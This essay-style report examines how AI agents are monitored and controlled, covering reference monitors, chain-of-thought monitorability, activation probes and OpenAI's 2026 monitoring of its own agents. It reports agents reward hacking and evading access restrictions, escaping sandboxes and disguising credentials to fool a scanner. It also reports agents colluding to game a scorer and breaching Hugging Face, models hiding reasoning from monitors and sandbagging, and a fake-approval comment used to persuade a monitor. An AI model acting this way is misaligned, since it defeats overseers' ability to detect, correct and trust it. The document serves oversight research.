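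The usual remedy is to prevent programs from changing their code at all. Computers divide memory into blocks called pages, and the hardware can mark each page as writable, executable or both. Many operating systems try to ensure that no page is both, so a program can't write instructions into a page and then run them there. Tigress' *Self Modify*, a guide to a tool that disguises programs by making them rewrite themselves, therefore tells users to compile the result with settings that make its code pages writable. Some legitimate programs also need exceptions, including the parts of web browsers that translate a website's scripts into machine code as the scripts run.

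Code signing lets an operating system check a program for tampering before running it. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from the program file, and the operating system checks the signature with the matching public key. If even one byte of the file has changed since it was signed, the check fails and the operating system can refuse to run the program. A valid signature shows who approved the code, but not that the code is safe.

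Neither remedy stops an AI agent from modifying itself in the ways described earlier. Agent code is often a script in a language such as Python, which the hardware treats as data for another program, the interpreter, to read and carry out. An agent can rewrite the script without changing the interpreter's code or invalidating its signature. Weights are also data. Signing the scripts and weights would give the same protection, but like an approved list of weights, it would end unsupervised self-modification.

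Another approach is to allow the changes and prove that they are harmless. The usual way to prove a program correct is to show, for each instruction, that if one condition holds before it runs, another holds afterwards. This normally assumes that the instructions don't change. In *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007), Cai, Shao and Vaynberg drop this assumption and treat code like any other data in memory, so that a condition can also specify which instruction is in a particular memory cell.

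The adding program from the first section shows how such a proof can go. At the start of each pass, the condition is:

line 1 refers to cell 100 + *k*, and the total is the sum of the first *k* numbers

This is true at the beginning, when *k* and the total are both 0. Line 1 then adds the number in cell 100 + *k*, so the total becomes the sum of the first *k* + 1 numbers. Line 2 changes line 1 to refer to cell 100 + *k* + 1. The condition now holds with *k* + 1 in place of *k*, and it will hold on every later pass until the list ends, so the proof covers every form that line 1 will take.

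Cai and colleagues proved their method sound in the Coq proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They used the method on a series of programs that run on x86 hardware or on a simulator of another processor. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques* later ran an automatic analyser, also proved correct in Coq, on several of their examples.

Buzzetti (2026) writes in *Smocq*, an entry in a student research competition, that there are still few ways to prove self-modifying programs safe. He verifies a toy program but only sketches the proof for a realistic hot patcher, a program that repairs running software.

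These proofs also require someone to describe in advance what the program will write. That is easy for the adding program, which changes one number in a predictable way. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's language model could write almost any code, so a proof would have to cover all of it, or the system would have to reject whatever the proof didn't cover.

### A language model in the monitor's place

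*Tether* (2026) reports that many developers of AI agents now have a second language model review each command before the agent runs it. Such a reviewer can make judgements that a reference monitor can't, but it fails at least one of Anderson's requirements outright.

Nobody can verify a model with 27 billion weights. GCOS III had at most 300,000 instructions and was too big to verify, and the model has roughly 100,000 times as many weights. People can test the model on thousands of commands, but as with the Air Force panel's break-in teams, a clean result shows only that the testers found no failure.

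Whether a language model can be a tamperproof monitor depends on what counts as tampering. Its weights may be on another computer where the agent can't change them, which would satisfy a strict reading of the requirement. But the agent can still influence the model's decision through the text it submits, for example by adding a comment to a command claiming that an administrator has already approved it, which the model might accept as true. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents to operating systems, argues that a security rule in an agent's prompt can't work as a reference monitor, because the untrusted text it is supposed to control arrives in the same input and can override it. Moving the check to a separate model doesn't fully solve the problem, since that model still reads text the agent controls. I think such a monitor fails the requirement in practice, because anyone who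 can persuade it doesn't need to alter it.

A language model can meet the remaining requirement, that the system always invoke it, only if an ordinary program intercepts every action, sends it to the model and waits for an answer. If the agent finds a way around that program, the model cannot check the action, however good its judgement is.

Several projects in 2026 responded by returning to the reference monitor. *Tether* proposes one for agents that type commands in a terminal, with rules that can depend on the agent's earlier actions, as the two-state machine's do. Its policy language is part of Lean 4, a programming language that also checks proofs, so the verified policy compiles directly into the running monitor. This addresses the requirement that a monitor be verifiable, which is the one a language model fails most clearly.

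Terminal commands are awkward to check, though. *Tether* notes that earlier monitors for agents assumed that each action was a structured request with a known meaning and an explicit target. A command such as "run cleanup.py" doesn't show which files the script will delete, and by Rice's theorem, no checker can always work this out from the script. A monitor can refuse such commands or check each file access as the script makes it.

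*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) deals with text written to persuade the monitor. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file for the agent to follow. The paper's computer-checked proofs cover a monitor that decides whether an agent may read an untrusted source based only on which tool will fetch the text, so the text's wording can't influence the decision. The agent may still be deceived by what it reads, and the monitor then has to limit what the agent can do.

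*Kairos* puts its monitor on the host computer, where it checks everything that passes between the agent and the outside world. The paper assumes, without proving it, that the monitor is tamperproof and small. It also explains that simple rules are not enough for agents, because whether an action is legitimate often depends on what the user wanted and where the instructions came from, and nobody can write all of that down in advance. A monitor that can only allow or refuse will therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

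A proof that a monitor enforces its policy doesn't help if the policy is too permissive. If a user asks an agent to clean up a project folder, the policy has to let the agent delete files there, so even a verified monitor will let it delete the only copy of a month's work. A language model might notice that the file looks important, so it's worth using one too, as long as the decision to block an action doesn't rest on it alone.

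## Monitors that read a model's reasoning

A language model makes a poor reference monitor, but it can read an agent's chain of thought, which may show the purpose of an action before the agent takes it.

### From a record to an alarm

The monitor is usually an ordinary language model whose prompt contains criteria, such as an instruction to look for credible signs of sabotage, and a record of what the agent has done. The monitor answers yes or no, or gives a score. In the experiments in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), monitors read the record up to the latest step and gave that step a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

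The monitor raises an alarm when a step's score is above a set threshold. Suppose a developer tries the monitor on 1,000 harmless steps and 100 harmful ones. If 10 of the harmless steps and 80 of the harmful ones score above 70, a threshold of 70 catches 80% of the harmful steps with a false alarm rate of 1%. Lowering the threshold to 50 might catch 90 harmful steps but also flag 50 harmless ones.

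*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, compares monitors that read only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything. OpenAI generally uses the last kind.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much a monitor gains from reading an agent's reasoning. The agent was a reasoning model from the same family as OpenAI's o3-mini, in training on programming tasks. The monitor was GPT-4o, a less capable model, and it checked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, the agent had learned to end a program before the tests could run, in a way that the grader counted as a pass. The agent often stated its plan openly in its reasoning, in phrases like "Let's hack". GPT-4o caught about 95% of these hacks when it could read both the reasoning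 and the actions, and about 60% when it could read only the actions.

Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. OpenAI and some other developers therefore try to hide the chain of thought from graders during training. The grader scores only the answer or the actions, so making the reasoning look good doesn't directly increase the reward. A monitor can still read the reasoning and alert people, as long as its verdict doesn't affect the reward.

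The policy takes away one way for developers to correct bad reasoning directly. It is also easy to break by accident. OpenAI found that it had graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, but concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research, an outside group, judged in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

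### Why hard tasks may leave a readable trace

The main argument for relying on the chain of thought comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. The argument starts from the structure of the Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading language models.

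1. A Transformer computes each new token in a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones.
2. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as text and then reads it.
3. A task that needs a long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore forces the model to write some of its reasoning.
4. Models learn from human text, so by default they write in language that people can read.

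If each layer could do one step of a calculation, a model with 60 layers could do 60 steps in a row without writing anything. For a calculation of 600 steps, it would have to write down intermediate results several times.

When a task is hard enough that a model needs to write out its reasoning, a monitor can read some of that reasoning. Planning an undetected theft of its own weights may well be that hard for a model, but deleting a folder isn't. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less reliable.

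Even on a hard task, a model may write out only the harmless part of its reasoning. For example, it could work out in text how to reorganise a database but decide, without writing it down, to leave one table out. Further training could also make the text less like ordinary language, and a new architecture could let a model reason at length in internal numbers. Korbak and colleagues add that a model that knows about the monitor might deliberately hide its reasoning.

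Models also leave out influences on their answers without being told to hide them. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers added hints to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

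Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so these results don't contradict the argument about hard tasks. But they show that a monitor can't treat a chain of thought as a complete account of why a model acted. Exame also mentions work by Zaman and Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful counted as faithful by other measures.

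Guan and colleagues argue that the reasoning doesn't have to be faithful in every respect, because a monitor only needs to predict a particular property of the agent's behaviour. This seems right, but a plausible false explanation can do more harm than no explanation. In a simulated security exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it read only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. Exame reports that OpenAI disclosed neither the number of records nor the reason for the difference, so generalising from these figures would be unwise. Related models may miss the same problems, just as models can be lenient towards their own work.

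### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a property of an agent's behaviour. It depends on both the agent and the monitor. For example, a chain of thought in French may contain all the information needed for the prediction, but a monitor that can't read French can't use it.

Guan and colleagues measure it with a score they call g-mean²:

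g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The score is the true positive rate (the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches) multiplied by the true negative rate (1 minus the false alarm rate). Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 runs. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time, but its score is 0 × 1 = 0. A monitor that catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990 scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Random guessing scores 0.25. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't rise just because an agent misbehaves less often, so it allows a fairer comparison between agents.

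The researchers also need to know what the agent really did. This is sometimes easy. If a coding task is impossible and the agent's program passes the tests anyway, the agent must have cheated. In other cases, experts list the known ways of solving a maths or physics problem, and the monitor has to find one of them in the reasoning behind a correct answer.

It is harder to tell whether a hint influenced an answer, because the agent might have given the same answer without it. Guan and colleagues run the agent with and without the hint and compare the results. In one of their examples, an agent without the hint guesses at random among four choices, so it picks the hinted answer 25% of the time. With the hint, it picks that answer 85% of the time. The hint must therefore account for at least (0.85 − 0.25) ÷ 0.85, or about 71%, of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags at least this share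 of the hinted answers gets a true positive rate of 1. If it flags only 60%, it gets 0.60 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.85.

This scoring can overstate how well a monitor performs. In the example, the agent follows the hint in 80 of every 100 runs and guesses in the rest. The monitor has to flag only 60 runs for a perfect score, so it could miss a quarter of the runs where the agent followed the hint.

In the first results, from December 2025, OpenAI used 13 evaluations in 24 environments and found that most leading reasoning models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than those that read only the actions and answers. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor.

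Model size affects monitoring because a larger network can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI trained a series of models of different sizes and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But the small model used more computing power in total and was sometimes slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and one mid-sized model didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

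Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, did not seem to reduce monitorability much. In two large training runs, average monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a notable dip midway through the GPT-5.1 Codex Max run. Guan and colleagues warned that two runs were too few for a firm conclusion and that much larger runs might have a different effect.

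Asking the agent a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", also helped the monitor. It helped less when the monitor saw the agent's answer without the reasoning behind it. OpenAI concluded that models are less forthcoming in their answers than in their chains of thought.

All the monitors in this study were OpenAI models, which may have understood other OpenAI models more easily. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, instead have a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. This method is easy to apply to existing records, but they say it doesn't replace tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

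In April 2026, OpenAI released some of its evaluations so that other developers could report comparable results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports such results and finds that the Beam model matches GLM-5.3-Flash on the maths and physics tests and on science questions with an encoded hint.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

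OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some of them nearly or completely empty. When the two models' chains of thought were equally long, the gap mostly closed at longer lengths. The gap remained in two sets of tests, including one in which a patient's opinion influenced the model's diagnosis. Astra's diagnoses shifted towards the patient's opinion, but its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for those diagnoses.

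Monitors that read only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but partly because Astra hid stolen figures more clumsily. Monitors that read everything, as OpenAI's do when they check Astra's work, generally did worse.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could control its chain of thought. The researchers gave it a question together with an instruction about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words or alternating between capital and small letters. In one case, they told it to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. Only months earlier, OpenAI had published an article called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The table compares the two models on this and related tests:

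| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about its reasoning, in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without written reasoning, in human working time (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor of the chain of thought catches, after an instruction to hide them (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

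AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would make the 30.9 minutes too high.

In another test, the researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but they didn't tell it to hide anything. Astra then wrote much less. The monitor of its chain of thought had caught every attack when Astra didn't know about it, but now it caught fewer. A monitor that also read Astra's actions still caught them all.

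Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch because it looks like honest mistakes. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system caught almost none of it in either Astra or Sol, so this weakness is not new with Astra. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed.

The argument about hard tasks held up better. The researchers asked Astra to work on software while secretly solving difficult maths problems that it could solve only with written reasoning. Astra solved some, but a monitor that read everything always detected it. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside innocent-looking text. So the argument still seems to apply to Astra, but to fewer tasks, because Astra can do much more without writing anything.

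OpenAI stresses that most of these failures occurred when researchers told Astra to evade the monitor, and that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But a monitor produced these counts, so some of the difference could come from cases it missed. I doubt missed cases explain most of the difference, since many of the flagged behaviours, such as deleting data without permission, would be visible in the models' actions.

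It is not clear why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the chain of thought to any significant extent, and quite confident that architecture changes were not responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that passes information through some layers more than once before the model writes a token. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

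Later research suggests that the decline will continue. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better initial training and some architectural changes help models reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase models' control over their chain of thought. They call these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) also reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

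OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models behave well. One alternative it is investigating is to monitor what happens inside the network.

### Probes that read activations

A model's activations are the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text, such as the hidden states in the weight-editing experiments. A probe is a small program that calculates a score from them. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

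score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)))

Here the *x*'s are the activations. A training program chooses the weights (the *w*'s) and *b* so that labelled examples of bad behaviour score high and harmless examples score low. A real probe uses thousands of activations, but in an example with three, if the activations are 2, −1 and 3, the weights are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and *b* is −1, the total is 0.5 and the score is about 0.62. With a threshold of 0.9, the probe would not raise an alarm.

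Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model already computes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes did about as well as a language-model monitor at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. They then had the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide. The work led Google to use probes in Gemini, but these check users' requests, not the behaviour of agents.

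Earlier probes worked less well on long texts. Suppose a probe averages its scores over all tokens, and 10 suspicious tokens score 8 while the rest score 0. The average is 0.8 in a text of 100 tokens, but only 0.008 in a text of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues reduced the problem by using the highest score, or the highest average over a short stretch of text. Their probes remained vulnerable to attackers who adapted their requests.

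Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the model had said something it had good reason to believe was false. They then applied the probes to agents that had both an ordinary task and a secret one the user hadn't asked for. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the activations for the answers "Yes" and "No".

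They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful step scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

| Test | Best probe | Best language-model monitor, reading only actions |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The probes are only slightly more accurate than the language-model monitors, so the stronger reason to use them is that they need much less compute. The language-model monitors could not see the chain of thought, so the comparison doesn't show that probes are better than reading it. The researchers left the chain of thought out because they expect it to become less useful in future models.

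Another of their experiments shows that a probe can detect lies that no reader of the text can. Two models both denied having the same hidden goal, but one was telling the truth and the other was lying. With the reasoning removed, the two conversations had the same structure, yet the probe detected 94% of the lies with a false alarm rate of 3%.

The probes detect false statements, not bad intentions, so they could miss an agent that misleads someone with true statements. Most of the training conversations were artificial. A probe also needs access to the model's activations, which an outside evaluator may not have.

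Developers also train a probe on the activations of one model, so they would have to retest it after every edit to the model's weights, just as they would repeat a safety evaluation. If they had to retrain it, they could reuse Hollinsworth and colleagues' data, because the labels mostly don't depend on which model produces the activations.

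## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents in 2026

OpenAI uses language models and probes to monitor the agents that work inside the company. Many of these agents write code and can access some of OpenAI's internal systems. They can also inspect the code behind its safeguards and may try to change it, so they could interfere with the programs that monitor them.

### Reading sessions after they end

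In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that had been checking its coding agents for five months. According to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor is GPT-5.4 Thinking. It receives the full record of a session, including the agent's chain of thought, the tools it used and what they returned. It assigns a category and a severity and alerts people to suspicious cases within 30 minutes after the session ends.

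The monitor had processed tens of millions of sessions by then. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as an agent that schemes coherently.

In one flagged session, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised its actions and split the work into steps that each looked harmless, then switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI's review came too late to affect that session, but it found that the developer's instructions had encouraged this behavior, and OpenAI rewrote them. This made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them.

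It is hard to say how reassuring the absence of top-severity cases is, because OpenAI can't yet measure with confidence how many cases the monitor misses in ordinary use. If ten sessions deserved the top level, a monitor that catches 95% of such sessions would almost certainly flag at least one, but a monitor that catches 5% would have a 60% chance of flagging none.

OpenAI has some evidence about what its monitor misses. The monitor flagged every session that employees had reported separately, and it made no mistakes in a test where an agent tried to sabotage changes to code. But employees can report only what they notice, probably the conspicuous cases, and OpenAI says the test is easier than real use in several respects.

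Less than 0.1% of the agents' traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups, was outside the monitor's coverage. For scale, 0.1% of 20 million sessions is 20,000. An agent in one of those setups would not have to deceive the monitor to avoid detection by it.

### Few real cases among many alarms

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful sessions are rare. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI. Suppose agents run 10 million sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of the harmful sessions with a false alarm rate of 0.1%:

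| | Sessions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | About 10,095 |

Only 95 of the 10,095 alarms are real, just under 1%. If each alarm takes 10 minutes to review, one person working 40 hours a week needs about 42 weeks to get through them. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time, and people struggle to stay attentive under those conditions.

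If the monitor blocks sessions automatically, it interrupts 10,000 harmless ones and still lets 5 harmful ones through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If an unnecessary interruption wastes half an hour, the false alarms waste 5,000 hours in total, or about 53 hours for each harmful session stopped. Losing that much time is justified to prevent the theft of a database, but not to keep a folder tidy.

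OpenAI's moderate alerts were rarer than the alarms in this example. It got about 1,000 alerts in tens of millions of sessions, which is at most roughly 1 in 10,000 sessions. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to review easily. OpenAI could get so few because its monitor is accurate, or because it sets the threshold high and misses more. Anthropic also leaves nearly all of this filtering to programs.

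### Monitoring a whole sequence of actions

The March monitor read sessions that had already ended, which is less useful if a session lasts for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. When this model ran into a restriction, it often kept looking for a way round it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user.

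In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only on Slack. It instead followed the public benchmark's instructions to submit results to GitHub, a website for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its work. Other participants used the result in record-setting entries.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential. The model disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing so. A control that checks one action at a time can approve every step of such a plan, so OpenAI wanted a monitor that evaluates where the whole sequence of actions is leading.

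OpenAI paused internal use of the model, trained it to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that reads the session as it develops. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. This is quick and leaves the decision to someone who knows the task. But the user also wants the task finished, and may be too willing to believe the alarm is false.

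OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, though the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, but OpenAI gives no figures. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. One was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to shut down on its machine, which timed out before it ran. The low rating makes sense if severity measures the damage done, but a monitor should preferably catch such a command whether or not it fails.

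OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That day, it found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were being tested on how well they could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the compromise, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

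The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got out through a shared service that supplied them with software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later joined the attack. They seem to have mainly been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

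Many of the agents had little chance of passing honestly. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

OpenAI monitored this environment with security tools that detect unusual activity on networks and accounts. Its monitors of agents' reasoning did not cover this test. They had concentrated on coding agents and, by one of OpenAI's accounts, on the main training runs. The March monitor could therefore cover more than 99.9% of coding traffic and still miss the attack entirely. Anderson's requirement that a system always invoke its monitor applies to everything an agent can do, so a coverage figure for coding alone can't show that OpenAI met it.

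The agents' reasoning contained plenty of evidence that a monitor could have used. One agent wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the board. Others recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, then joined it. OpenAI later searched the records of earlier training runs and found that cheating and unauthorised probing of the environment had increased during training, so some of the evidence had been available for weeks.

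People at OpenAI also had several warnings. A team had seen an agent use an earlier message board and reach the internet without permission in May, and more followed:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detects a network scan | Staff trace it to agents in a test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Monitoring raises an alert after the shared service fails | OpenAI takes the service offline, rebuilds it and resumes testing on 7 July |
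| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stops the test and finds the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the alert of 27 June. The tool worked, and the staff who investigated correctly traced the activity to agents using a message board, but they decided the test could continue. A more sensitive monitor would not have helped with that decision. Even after the July outage, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its importance.

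The response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents inside OpenAI's own systems extended their access and read a store of secrets that included credentials for the security tool's sensors. OpenAI's timeline lists no use of these credentials, but the monitor was hardly tamperproof if the agents it watched could obtain them.

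### What OpenAI changed in August

OpenAI extended its monitoring of reasoning to training and evaluation runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a system with several stages:

1. Probes check the model's activations at every token it produces.
2. If a probe finds something suspicious, automated investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.
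3. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step requires staff to have a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. This change may be more useful than better detection. OpenAI was also working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

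The stages help reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, a monitor raised 95 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Suppose a second, more careful monitor reads only those cases, confirms 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. People then receive about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half are real instead of 1%, but missed cases rise from 5 to about 14. These figures assume that the second monitor is no more likely to err on cases that misled the first, which may not be true if the two models are related.

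Using the compute-intensive investigators only on suspicious cases also saves compute, as it did in Google's experiments with probes for Gemini. OpenAI still estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers.

OpenAI required the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring.

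OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July attack through the expanded system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to stop them. But OpenAI designed the expansion after studying this attack, so the replay is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack.

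### Reviewing afterwards and blocking beforehand

OpenAI's monitors differ in how early they act:

| Monitor | When it acts | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| For coding agents (March) | Within 30 minutes of the end of a session | Nothing directly, but people can investigate |
| For the long-running model (July) | During the session | The session, until the user decides |
| For training and evaluation (August) | During the run, with an alert in about 30 minutes | The run, if staff pause it |
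| Auto-review in Codex | Before an action that needs special permission | That action |

The auto-review mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has another model examine certain actions before the agent carries them out. It blocks risky actions or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments on records of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, but it was not in use during the test.

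A 30-minute delay is acceptable for some kinds of harm but far too long for others. The agents breached Hugging Face more than a day after leaving their sandbox, so a prompt alert could have ended the attack before it did much damage. But during the breach, on 11 July, an agent first viewed confidential data on Hugging Face three minutes after uploading a file there, and only a check before the action could have prevented that.

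The obvious response is to check every action first, but this can be expensive. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session and each check lasts 3 seconds. The checks add 10 minutes. If each one also has a 0.1% chance of wrongly blocking a harmless action, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If a monitor checks all 200 actions in a session and raises a false alarm on about 0.1% of them, it would interrupt nearly one session in five. If it checks only 5 of those actions, as in a system that reviews only requests for special permission, the chance of interrupting a session falls to about 0.5%. But the monitor then misses harm that an agent can do with its ordinary permissions, and harm that results from a series of individually harmless actions.

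It therefore makes sense to check the few irreversible actions beforehand, monitor the whole sequence as it happens, and review the records later for anything the earlier checks missed. OpenAI's monitors now do each of these in at least some settings. According to Tarre, OpenAI said when it presented the March system that faster reviews could eventually allow checks before an action.

### The September pause and the proposal for safety cases

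In September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. Business Today reports that the new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. Containment had failed, but people found out within 18 minutes, compared with more than a week in the earlier incident.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured,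 evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the main parts of the proposal:

- Alignment training should make the model less likely to misbehave. Developers should remove flawed tasks from the training data, avoid rewarding cheating, and track whether the model recognises that somebody is testing it.
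- Containment should hold if the model misbehaves anyway. Developers should repeatedly use their own models to attack the sandboxes and every service the model can reach.
- Monitoring should detect misbehaviour while it is happening, page somebody and automatically pause the run before it causes harm.

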